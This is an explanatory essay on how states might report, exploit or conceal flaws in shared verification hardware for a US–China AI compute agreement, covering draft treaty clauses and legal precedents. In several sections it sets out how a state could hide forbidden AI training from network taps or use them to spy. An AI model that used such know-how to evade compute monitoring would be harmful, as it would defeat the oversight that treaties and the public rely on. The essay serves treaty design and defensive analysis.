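# Reporting, exploiting or hiding flaws in shared arms-control verification technology for AI

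## What shared verification technology is, and what a state can do with a flaw in it

Shared verification technology consists of the devices, software and protocols that all parties to an agreement rely on to check whether each of them is keeping it. It is modeled on nuclear arms control, where engineers have designed instruments that measure the radiation from a warhead, analyze it inside a closed electronic system and give inspectors only a yes or a no, because the full measurement would reveal how the weapon works. Researchers now want comparable technology for artificial intelligence, so that rival governments, above all the United States and China, can confirm that the other side respects an agreed limit without either handing over its models or its customers' data.

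Shared verification equipment can have flaws, and a state that finds one may benefit from exploiting it. The state can report the flaw, quietly exploit it or keep it for later. No government has yet faced that choice over AI, because no AI agreement that relies on shared equipment is in force. Most of the evidence on how states would behave therefore comes from other fields, mainly software security, nuclear arms control, disease reporting and competition law.

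Outsiders must be able to check whether a limit on AI is being followed, and many proposals start with limits on computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Scher and colleagues consider this practical to verify because frontier AI takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Other rules could cover how the chips are used, such as which models a company runs and for what purpose. To check those, a rival has to learn something about the traffic inside a working data center.

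### How one proposed system would work

Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, describes a system for exactly that situation. It is a working draft, and nobody has built the whole of it. It has two roles. The prover is the state whose activity is under scrutiny, together with its companies, and the verifier is the state that checks it. Cankaya assumes the worst of both: the prover wants to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The checking would go roughly like this:

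1. A network tap, a device on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world, copies the passing traffic and computes a hash of each stretch of it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint. Identical data always give the same one, altered data give a different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the data.
2. The hashes leave the building over a glass fiber that splits in two, so that both states receive the same signal. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap has sent out nothing else. It also keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch contained.
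3. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The data stay in the prover's data center. The prover feeds them into a sealed room with no outside network, which holds at least three sets of computers: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party.
4. Each set checks the data against the hashes, runs the AI computation again and screens the result for breaches of the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the sets agree, and both states receive it.

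A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different result, an investigation follows, since the cause may be a technical fault. These checks do not cover a data center whose existence the verifier does not suspect. One reader pointed out this gap, which Cankaya leaves to other methods.

Random sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to check. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Cankaya's figures, 300 clean checks give 95% confidence that violations make up less than 1% of the records, and 3,000 clean checks lower that bound to 0.1%, however large the data center. These figures hold only if each check reliably detects a violation in the record being checked and every computation has left a record that the verifier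 can sample.

The system also does not need to stop every attack. Cankaya borrows an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied adversaries that cheat only if they expect not to be caught. Such an adversary stays honest as long as the probability of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the gain from cheating. If a state knows of a flaw that lets it evade the equipment, its probability of detection drops, perhaps to almost zero, while everyone else still believes the old figure.

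### Cheating flaws and spying flaws

A cheating flaw lets a prover break the rules while the technology reports compliance. A spying flaw lets a verifier learn secrets beyond the agreed answer on whether the prover complied. Cankaya plans against both, though without using these names.

The precautions against spying cover even very small leaks. The taps send no timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide stolen data in their last digits. Instead, the two states record the time themselves when a hash arrives. A computer in the sealed room could also give a wrong answer on purpose, so that the sets disagree and no verdict comes out. The missing verdict would itself convey one bit of information. Cankaya therefore wants the two states to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate, because the verifier's computers in that room work directly on the prover's most valuable data,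 and leaking even a few bits could be consequential.

Both states should assume that some flaws survive into the finished system. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rivals could trust but, in Cankaya's account, failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. A review that the draft quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. A state can also search for flaws in secret, which makes the problem worse. It can build a replica of the whole setup at home and test attacks on it without going near a deployed device.

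How hard a flaw is to repair depends on where it is. The sealed room is programmable so that the states can screen for new things as the rules change. If its software has a flaw, engineers can write a correction, which both sides examine before it is installed. The tap is deliberately not programmable. Cankaya wants minimal, fixed logic there because a device without software gives a hacker very little to rewrite. But a software update probably couldn't fix a mistake in that logic, a drawback the draft does not spell out. Someone would have to replace the devices in every monitored data center, and both states would have to inspect the new ones. Cankaya asks for hardware that suppliers could deliver in weeks or months. Even if they managed that, the flaw would remain for that long after its discovery.

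The two cases also differ in whether past cheating can still be caught. Better software in the sealed room can recheck stored records, so it may catch a prover that fooled last year's version. If a tap failed to record something, later software can't catch it because there is no stored fingerprint to check.

### One tap in two countries

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to limit AI and have installed the same tap in all their large data centers. A's engineers discover that the tap does not record certain traffic passing through it.

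The discovery means that B can no longer rely on the sampling arithmetic. If A moved all its forbidden work into the unrecorded traffic, the recorded traffic would contain no violations, and B would have no chance of drawing one whether it made 300 checks or three million. Every check would come back clean, and each result would be correct for the traffic it covered. Another layer of the system could still expose A. Cankaya suggests comparing the computing that the records account for with what the hardware could have done, and sending the machines timed questions that they can answer quickly enough only if their memory holds the agreed data. The flaw in the tap becomes a cheating flaw in the full sense only if those checks also miss the gap.

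B uses the same tap as A, so a flaw in it affects both states. A reader of Cankaya's draft asked whether the roles of prover and verifier would switch between American and Chinese soil. Under a mutual agreement they would have to, and Scher and colleagues likewise provide for independent verification by both the United States and China. Each state is then the prover at home and the verifier abroad. Any flaw A's engineers find in the taps in A's data centers is also in the taps in B's, which A relies on to know what B is doing. If the flaw lets A hide work, B can hide work too once someone there finds it (security researchers call this independent discovery of a flaw someone already knows "rediscovery"). Similarly, a flaw that could let A read B's secrets also leaves A's own secrets exposed.

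A flaw in shared verification technology usually affects both states, but not always. Cankaya wants each state to rely on chips made at home, and would build each tap from several devices with separate supply chains, so a defect from one factory might exist on one side only. But both states must use the same rules for slicing the traffic and computing the hashes, or the prover could never reproduce the tap's output. An error in those rules would therefore be in every tap, regardless of who made it. Even when both states have the same flaw, they may not benefit from it equally. A state with many more chips can use it to get more work past the tap, and a state that is behind in AI may have a stronger motive to do so.

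It looks nearly impossible for A to fix a cheating flaw secretly, because the taps it needs to fix are in B's buildings, where B inspects the hardware and would notice a change. A spying flaw is easier to fix secretly. A controls its own data centers, including the equipment that relays signals out of them, and might be able to close the leak at home while leaving it open in B. The case for reporting may therefore be weaker for spying flaws than the symmetry suggests, at least where a one-sided defense exists.

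### Report, exploit or retain

If A reports the flaw, it tells either B or a technical secretariat, a jointly governed body that would run the verification system and receive such reports. A gives up a possible advantage and will probably pay for part of the repair. It also invites awkward questions about how long it has known and what it did in the meantime. In return, A gets a tap in B's data centers that it can trust again. B benefits immediately because it learns of the flaw without having to find it. But if the flaw can't be fixed for weeks or months, B also learns a way to cheat during that time, which is one reason the timing of disclosure matters so much.

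If A exploits the flaw, it gets computing that the agreement forbids, and B loses a protection that it still believes it has. B may be holding back its own AI program because it trusts those clean verdicts. Another layer of the system, an intelligence service or a defector could expose A. If something odd shows up in the data, A can try blaming a malfunction. Cankaya concedes that a technical mismatch does not show whether malice, a software error or a cosmic ray caused it, and that this weakens deterrence. B might also find the flaw and exploit it, which neither state wants. Both would then be racing to develop AI while the system reported compliance, each believing that it alone had gained a lead.

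A can also keep the flaw and leave it unused. Retention means knowingly keeping a flaw unreported, whether or not the finder uses it. Exploitation is therefore retention plus use, but retention without use has different motives. A may want insurance, so that it could catch up faster if B ever left the agreement or turned out to be cheating. The decision to keep the flaw breaks no limit and causes B no loss that it could point to. But the flaw also remains in B's data centers, so A knows that a clean verdict on B is weaker evidence of compliance than it appears. Whether keeping the flaw is worth this weaker check on B depends mostly on how likely B is to find it and how soon A would notice. Joint red teams, in which people from both states attack the system to find its flaws, would change those odds.

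Other countries and the public in A and B have the clearest interest in flaws being reported. They gain nothing from a secret flaw, and if the limit exists to prevent a catastrophe, they bear the consequences when it fails.

### Where things stood in early December 2026

The technology exists as prototypes and test racks. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of racks with H100 servers, where a government-funded red team has authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. That openness is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a state would behave under a treaty, because nobody's security depends on the testbed yet and a finder loses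 nothing by publishing a flaw. Much of the engineering is also unfinished. Cankaya's list of open problems includes how to install and power the taps securely, and how a tap's processors, when they disagree, could raise an alarm that a hostile state cannot suppress.

Diplomacy has produced a channel for discussing AI incidents but no verified limits. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that followed ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Late that night the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents,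 and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident or notification was meant. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. By early December, no report had surfaced that the channel was working.

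Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how that would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

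No published draft treaty is known to contain a clause on reporting flaws in verification equipment, though one may exist. The main components that Scher and colleagues list for their agreement are a governing council with a technical body to coordinate verification, controls on chips, restrictions on research, and measures for nonproliferation and enforcement. The list does not include a duty to report flaws, although they leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would have to write. The research restrictions could even discourage reporting, because they would cover research that endangers verification. Read literally, that includes an engineer's search for flaws in a network tap. Unless the final text made an exception for people who search for flaws in order to fix them, A's engineers might have to admit to forbidden research to report what they had found.

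## The case for a binding duty to report

Without a reporting clause, a state that keeps a flaw to itself has broken no promise. Supporters of a binding duty want to make that silence a breach, so that other parties would not have to prove that the state used the flaw, or even that it meant to use it.

Supporters of a binding duty start from the fact that the equipment is common property. If A finds a hole in the tap and keeps quiet, it lowers the value of every clean verdict the system produces, including those on which B and third countries base their own restraint. A has then made a decision about other countries' security without consulting them. A's self-interest is not a reliable safeguard, because A may underestimate how soon B will find the same hole. The agency that finds a flaw is often the one that gains from keeping it secret, while the harm falls on the rest of the government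 and on other countries. A duty also helps an official who wants to report, because an order to stay silent becomes an order to violate a treaty.

A reporting duty also makes silence an offense that can be exposed separately from cheating. A flaw may make cheating almost impossible to detect, but a defecting engineer or a leaked memo could still reveal that a state knew about the flaw. The expected penalty for A's silence is *r* × *S*, where *r* is the probability that B learns A knew and *S* is the penalty for silence. Without the duty, *S* is close to zero for a state that never used the flaw, however likely exposure is. But the duty doesn't raise *r* much by itself, and if B could almost never show that A knew, even a heavy penalty would deter little.

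### Microsoft's proposal

The best-known call for such a duty came from Microsoft, which in February 2017 proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to limit what states do to civilians' computers. Three months later the WannaCry ransomware locked more than 200,000 machines (Shen, *Microsoft on WannaCry Ransomware*, 2017). It spread with the help of an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded that governments should have to "report vulnerabilities to vendors rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them" (SecurityWeek, 2017). He argued mainly that governments could not keep their tools safe. He noted that flaws stored by the CIA had also appeared on WikiLeaks that year (iTnews, *Govts must report vulnerabilities to vendors*, 2017).

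It is less clear how strict the duty was meant to be. CyberScoop quoted Smith calling for "a new requirement", but in an interview with the public broadcaster WGBH, *Microsoft President Urges Nuclear-Like Limits on Cyberweapons* (2017), he spoke of a commitment to "do less hoarding", which a state could meet while still keeping some flaws secret. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in the matter, since it sells the software and has to deal with the damage. And the harm from WannaCry was only partly due to silence, because reporting a flaw prevents harm only if someone then makes the repair. Microsoft had released a fix in March, two months before the attack, and the worm spread through machines whose owners had not installed it.

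No such convention exists, but the proposal arguably fits treaty equipment better than it fits Windows. Governments justify keeping flaws in commercial software secret by saying they need them to catch criminals and spy on third countries. A flaw in a device built only to verify an AI agreement has neither use. The finder could use it to cheat or to spy beyond what the agreement allows, or could hold it in reserve, but would have trouble defending any of these to the other party. The proposal fits less well when it comes to who receives the report. Smith wanted governments to tell a vendor that wanted its product fixed, whereas A would be telling a rival, perhaps months before anyone could replace the taps.

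### What existing rules require

No treaty in force plainly obliges a state to tell another state about a flaw in computer equipment. The closest text is norm 13(j), one of eleven norms on state behavior in cyberspace that a UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015. A later group restated and explained it in a 2021 report. Under the norm, states "should encourage responsible reporting" of flaws in information and communications technology. They should also pass on what they know about ways to fix those flaws, so that the flaws do less harm.

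Under that wording, a government can encourage companies and researchers to report flaws, pass on every remedy it knows of, and still keep secret the flaws its own agencies find. The 2021 guidance addresses this problem more directly by mentioning "impartial legal frameworks" for deciding how to handle vulnerabilities, but only as something that states "could consider". A checklist in a United Nations progress report of July 2024 turns the guidance into six voluntary actions, including disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who test systems. None of the six would require a government to disclose the flaws it finds itself.

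The norm has not become stricter since. In the *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), which closed five years of talks among all member states, governments agreed that the norms are non-binding and do not prohibit anything that international law otherwise allows. They singled out five of the eleven norms for further comment, but 13(j) was not one of them. They also left the checklist unfinished. *Rules, Norms and Principles* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observes that people still confuse the voluntary norms with binding rules. A state that ignores 13(j) may attract criticism, but it has not broken the law. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm J* lists a measure on coordinated disclosure among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as a way to put the norm into practice, but that measure is not legally binding either. It also applies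 only to the organization's members, which include the United States but not China.

Since March 2026 these talks have taken place in a permanent body, the UN Global Mechanism, whose members disagree about whether to add binding rules. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, describe the same split in the earlier talks, where some states wanted to carry out the existing norms and others wanted new ones or a treaty. At the first full session in July 2026, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). In the debate on norms, Cuba asked for a binding instrument with permanent monitoring, while the European Union, South Korea and the Pacific island states wanted to put the existing norms into practice first, according to the UN transcript, *Substantive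 Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The Netherlands said the norms create mutual expectations even though they are not binding.

Hardly anyone in that debate raised the flaws that governments hold. Costa Rica mentioned responsible disclosure as a policy states should adopt, and Italy called for disclosure procedures and safeguards for good-faith researchers. China proposed new norms on AI, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains, but none on reporting. The Mechanism's working groups are due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Their topics center on critical infrastructure, and they can only make recommendations to the full membership, according to interface's *The UN’s New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*. A binding duty for AI verification is therefore unlikely to come from the Mechanism.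 It would have to be in the AI agreement itself, where only two or a handful of governments would have to accept it, instead of 193.

#### The minefield off Corfu

Supporters can find firmer law in an older case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges wrote that Albania's duty included "notifying, for the benefit of shipping in general, the existence of a minefield". Even if the mines had been laid too recently for a general notice, Albanian lookouts had seen the ships coming nearly two hours before the first explosion and could have warned them.

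The judgment supports the central idea of a reporting clause, that a state can be liable for failing to disclose a danger it did not create. It binds only the two parties, but it rests on a general principle of international law that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts against the rights of others. Applying that principle to a flaw in a network tap would be a stretch. The Court was dealing with a lethal hazard in Albania's own waters and relied partly on elementary considerations of humanity. A's silence concerns a weakness in devices that also stand in B's buildings, and the discovery of that weakness kills no one. No international court has extended the principle to a software flaw.

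#### Nuclear accidents

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident imposes a binding duty on states, and the United States and China have joined it. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after Swedish instruments picked up the fallout. If an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries it could affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state must report accidents involving private operators under its jurisdiction as well as those at its own plants.

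But the Convention requires a report only after an accident, not when a state discovers a weakness. In 1983, Soviet engineers at the Ignalina plant noticed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor, a defect that contributed to the Chernobyl disaster three years later. Even if the Convention had existed then, it would not have obliged Moscow to tell anyone. An AI agreement with the same trigger would require a report only after someone had begun using a flaw to cheat or spy, which is much too late.

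#### The EU's deadlines for companies

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has the most precise deadlines, but it binds companies. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers that sell digital products in the EU have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within windows of 24 and 72 hours, while most of the act's other obligations follow in December 2027, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026). The first deadline is for an initial warning and the second for a fuller notification, both counted from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The act exempts products made exclusively for national security or defense, and it does not require intelligence services to reveal the vulnerabilities they find.

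The duty has applied for less than three months, so there is little evidence yet of whether it works. The act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, but the article on fines is not due to apply until December 2027, so the duty has not yet been tested with those penalties in force. It does offer treaty drafters a model for reporting in stages. Its trigger has the same defect as that of the 1986 Convention, since a flaw that nobody has yet exploited falls outside the deadlines.

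### What counts as a flaw

A workable clause could be short, though nearly every noun in it would need a definition. It would require each party to report to the technical secretariat, within 72 hours, every flaw it knows of in the shared verification technology, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A party could ask for a delay in circulating the details but could not withhold the report, and failure to report would itself be a breach.

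The definition of "flaw" should cover weaknesses that allow cheating and those that allow spying, in procedures as well as devices. A predictable way of choosing which records to check is as useful to a cheat as a faulty tap. It is harder to decide what powers the definition should assume an attacker has. Chip makers have excluded some attacks that require physical access from their security promises, but under a treaty the inspected state owns the machines and has physical access to them. If drafters borrowed the industry's definition, a state could find a serious weakness, keep it secret and truthfully say it was not a flaw.

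The definition therefore has to follow the treaty's own assumptions. An annex could list the powers each side is assumed to have. On Cankaya's assumptions, the prover controls the building and the staff and can rehearse on a replica at home, while the verifier may have supplied some of the hardware and tampered with it. Any weakness that a party with those powers could exploit would be reportable. The duty would also cover any discovery that an assumption is false, such as a way to alter data without changing its fingerprint.

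The duty to report should also cover some partial weaknesses. Suppose A finds traffic that the tap misses but believes that another layer of checks would catch the hidden work. A may be wrong about how good that layer is, and two gaps that look harmless separately may be serious together. The secretariat can judge this better, so the clause should not let the finder decide that a gap is unimportant. To avoid overloading the secretariat, the parties could allow minor faults to go into a monthly list instead of an urgent report.

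The definition is most contentious for ordinary commercial parts. The computers in the sealed room have to re-run AI workloads, so they will probably contain chips and software also used elsewhere. A's intelligence service may know of a flaw in one of those products and value it for reasons unrelated to the agreement. A strict duty would force A to give it up. The parties could reduce this conflict by limiting the duty to flaws that can be exploited in the equipment as installed, and by using as few commercial parts as they can. They can't eliminate the conflict, and a government with large intelligence interests may refuse to sign for this reason alone.

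### When a state "knows"

The 72-hour reporting period could start on any of several dates, because governments learn of a flaw in stages. For example, an engineer at a contractor might notice something odd and write a note in March, a colleague might reproduce it in May, and a minister might hear about it in September, if at all.

If the reporting period began only when a minister or a designated office learned of the flaw, A could delay reporting by keeping the information from that office. Under the general law of state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, as does the conduct of people acting on the state's instructions. A treaty could apply the same principle to knowledge, so that A would be treated as knowing whatever staff at its military laboratories or their contractors know. That rule would be hard to evade but harsh, because A could be in breach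 over a note that nobody with authority had read. A sensible compromise would start the reporting period when anyone working for the state on the equipment has confirmed the flaw, and would separately require each state to have its agencies and contractors pass on such findings at once.

Private companies need their own rule because an AI company that hosts the taps may find a flaw without any government involvement. The 1986 Convention is a useful precedent because it covers private operators. The agreement could oblige each state to require its companies to report flaws, as the EU already does for exploited flaws and China does for vulnerabilities in network products. Each state would then be responsible for passing and enforcing the law, and for any reports it received.

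The Corfu judges also had to deal with Albania's denial that it knew about the mines. They refused to infer knowledge solely from the mines' presence in Albanian waters. But because Albania controlled the area, they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt. A treaty could adopt that approach for taps in A's own data centers. It would help less with a replica in a secret laboratory, where there would be little circumstantial evidence.

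#### Flaws that an AI system finds

AI makes it much harder to decide whether a state knows of a flaw. At the July session, several states described AI as automating the discovery of vulnerabilities, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026). In the spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and more than 99% were still unrepaired when the company announced the results, as disclose.io reported. If A runs such a system on a copy of the tap overnight, by morning it may have a list of two thousand suspected flaws that no human has read, and most may be false alarms.

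If the clause counted A as knowing of a flaw only once a person had read about it, A could leave the list unopened, or have another AI system use the results without showing them to anyone. Counting every line of output as knowledge would put A in breach within three days of any large search. The drafters could avoid both problems by distinguishing suspected flaws from confirmed ones. A would count as knowing of a flaw once a system it operates had shown in a test that the flaw works, whether or not a person had looked. A would have longer, perhaps 60 days, to test unconfirmed results or hand over the list. The figure is arbitrary, but without some deadline A could lawfully hide flaws in a backlog of untested results.

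A state can also learn of a flaw by spying. If A's agents inside B's government discover that B has found a hole in the tap, a report from A may expose the agents. An exception for intelligence sources would be easy to abuse, since A could claim that it learned of any flaw from such a source. It seems better to let A report the flaw without explaining how it learned of it.

### The report, its exceptions and the price of silence

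The clause should name one recipient and one deadline. Smith's proposal would have sent reports to the vendor, but the taps may have several makers in rival countries, and none of them could order a repair on both sides. The duty to report can be the same whether the other parties receive the details at the same time as the recipient or after an embargo, though that choice is a serious one.

Reporting in stages would suit a short deadline. Under the 1986 Convention, a state has to supply what it knows about an accident, such as its time, place, nature and probable cause, and update its report as the situation develops. For a flaw, the first notice could identify the affected component and say whether the flaw helps cheating or spying and whether the finder has seen signs of use. The second could give the technical detail engineers need to reproduce the flaw. The third could cover when the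 state first learned of the flaw and what it did in the meantime. This information is the most useful for judging past compliance, but requiring it is also the most likely to make a state stay silent. Drafters could give it a later deadline so that a government's argument over its own conduct does not delay the repair.

Exceptions in existing rules can exclude the cases that matter. The 1986 Convention allows a state to report an accident with a nuclear weapon but does not require it, and the EU act leaves out defense products. If an AI agreement let each party withhold a flaw whenever it judged that its national security so required, the duty would amount to little more than norm 13(j), because almost any flaw in this equipment touches national security. A safer concession is to let a state ask the secretariat to hold back the details for a fixed period, since the secretariat would at least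 know that a problem existed. The agreement must also exempt searches for flaws from any ban on research that endangers verification, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose.

The duty also needs penalties for states that stay silent. The 1986 Convention has none, only a procedure for settling disputes that members can partly opt out of, and norm 13(j) does not have even that. Fines suit companies but mean little to a great power. More plausible penalties are extra inspections at the silent state's expense, a temporary loss of its vote on technical matters, or a right for the other side to suspend some of its own obligations. If A faced the same penalty for keeping a flaw secret as for exploiting it, then once it had missed the reporting deadline it would have little reason not to exploit the flaw. Keeping a flaw without using it should therefore be penalised less than exploiting it,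 and reporting late should be penalised less than not reporting at all.

### Would a duty stop states from looking?

The duty covers only flaws that a government knows about, so a government could avoid it by not looking for them. It might tell its experts not to examine the taps, and flaws they would have found would stay in place. This is the most serious practical objection to a binding duty, but it holds only under certain conditions.

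A state that searches only to exploit flaws would never have reported any. If the duty makes it stop searching, the parties lose no repairs and one potential cheat knows less. A state that searches mainly to protect itself, and would have reported its finds anyway, has little reason to stop. The duty does damage when a state has both motives and searches only because it hopes to keep a few valuable flaws, since it would have reported the many others it found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search costs state A 100 units and turns up ten flaws. Each is worth 5 to A if the parties repair it, but two would be worth 40 each if A kept them. With no duty, A keeps those two and reports eight, for a total of 120, so the search is worthwhile. With a duty that A obeys, the ten reports bring in only 50, so A doesn't search and the parties lose eight repairs.

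The result depends heavily on the cost of searching, which AI is pushing down. If the same search cost 30, A would run it under the duty as well and would report all ten flaws. Joint red teams with a common budget would have a similar effect, because neither state would bear the whole cost. The agreement could also require a minimum amount of searching each year, which can make a state employ people and run tests but can't ensure that those people try hard.

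Fear of blame is harder to remove than cost. Each report raises the question of why the state did not find the flaw earlier, and under a strict rule on knowledge, an overlooked note becomes a violation. A cautious government may respond by searching less, or by searching without keeping records. But staying ignorant is also dangerous, because B may be secretly testing the same tap with no intention of obeying the rule, and if the government has stopped looking, only B will find the flaws.

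## The case for letting each state decide

An agreement could instead let each government decide, flaw by flaw, whether to report what its agencies had found. The United States and Britain already handle flaws in commercial software this way, and their intelligence services would have serious arguments for extending the practice to verification equipment.

### What an intelligence agency would argue

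Keeping a flaw secret can help A catch B spying. If A discovers a way to make the taps leak data, it can watch for that leak in its own data centers, wait for B to try it and perhaps feed B false information. If A reports the flaw, B will stop using it, and A may never learn what B had already taken. The argument is weaker for cheating flaws, because B would exploit them inside its own buildings, where the tap would miss the traffic A wants to see. A would then need separate evidence, such as electricity use or an informant.

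Reporting a flaw can also reveal secrets. A rule that lets A report a flaw without saying how it found out protects a source only if many people could have found the flaw. If six engineers in B know about an obscure error in the hashing rules, a report of that error gives B six people to investigate. The technical details might show B how good A's search tools are, or that A has an accurate replica of the sealed room. If the flaw is in a commercial chip, the report may expose a weakness in A's own military, which might use the same chip and need months to replace it.

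The agency would also want to keep a cheating flaw in reserve so that A could respond to a breach by B without first announcing that the agreement has failed. This matters most when A's evidence of the breach comes from a source too valuable to reveal.

An American agency would probably add that a duty to report would constrain the United States more than China. The United States has congressional committees, a free press and a history of leaks, so a breach there has some chance of becoming public, while in China the chance is presumably lower. If both governments quietly ignored the duty, the United States would be more likely to face consequences.

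### Two theories of secrecy

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long studied a similar choice in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), which is about clandestine military capabilities that lose much of their value once a rival knows about them. Revealing one may deter the rival but also lets it prepare a defense. In their account, a state tends to reveal a capability if it has substitutes and the rival would struggle to respond, and to conceal one that is unique and easy to counter. Late in the Cold War, the US Navy let Moscow see some of its skill at hunting Soviet submarines, while Washington kept secret a program for disrupting Soviet military command.

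By those criteria, A should conceal a flaw in the tap, because B could counter it completely by replacing the taps and A may not have another flaw like it. But states in Green and Long's theory reveal a capability to impress a rival, whereas A would report a flaw to have working taps in B's data centers again. None of their Cold War cases involves a similar benefit. The theory probably predicts what an agency will recommend if it sees the flaw as a weapon, but it is a poorer guide to what a government will decide if it depends on the taps for warning.

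Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) gives the agencies a different argument. Each state needs enough access to the other to check compliance, but that access can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. If any access sufficient to catch cheating would reveal too much, the two states will not make a deal, even when both would prefer one to an arms race. States have reason to fear this, since US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping on Saddam Hussein's security services.

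A duty to report flaws increases what each state has to reveal, so on Coe and Vaynman's reasoning it could make some governments refuse an agreement they would otherwise sign. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to monitoring AI computing and describes a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Daley's example is the 1963 negotiation over a ban on all nuclear tests, in which Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev offered three. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections.

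Flaw reports could reinforce this loop, because opponents could present each one as proof that nobody can verify the agreement. An agency might therefore claim that staying silent about a small flaw protects a useful treaty, but confidential reporting would protect it too. Daley wants a jointly trusted panel to test the system, keep sensitive methods secret and release its conclusions. Such a panel could also receive flaw reports.

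### How the United States decides

The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the best-documented example of national discretion. An equity, in this jargon, is an agency's stake in the decision. According to Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch*, the process began inside the National Security Agency in 2010 as a way for agencies to discuss zero-days, flaws that the maker of a product does not yet know about. In November 2017 the White House published a charter for it, which reversed years of secrecy, as Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, pointed out. Under the charter, a decision takes these steps:

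1. An agency that finds a new flaw, unknown to the public, sends it to a secretariat at the NSA with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, their experts have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If the experts fail, the Equities Review Board decides, by consensus where possible and otherwise by a majority of the agencies with a stake. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
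5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally informs the vendor within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at the case again a year later.

The board includes the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, as well as the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Departments concerned with protecting banks and power grids therefore have a say, although the secretariat belongs to an agency that wants to use flaws in its own operations.

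The members first consider defense: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether a fix is feasible. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations. They also consider how the government's relations with industry and other countries would change if others learned that it knew about the flaw. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for lawful purposes. But agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can restrict what the government discloses, so an agency that buys a hacking tool under a nondisclosure contract may be able to avoid the default.

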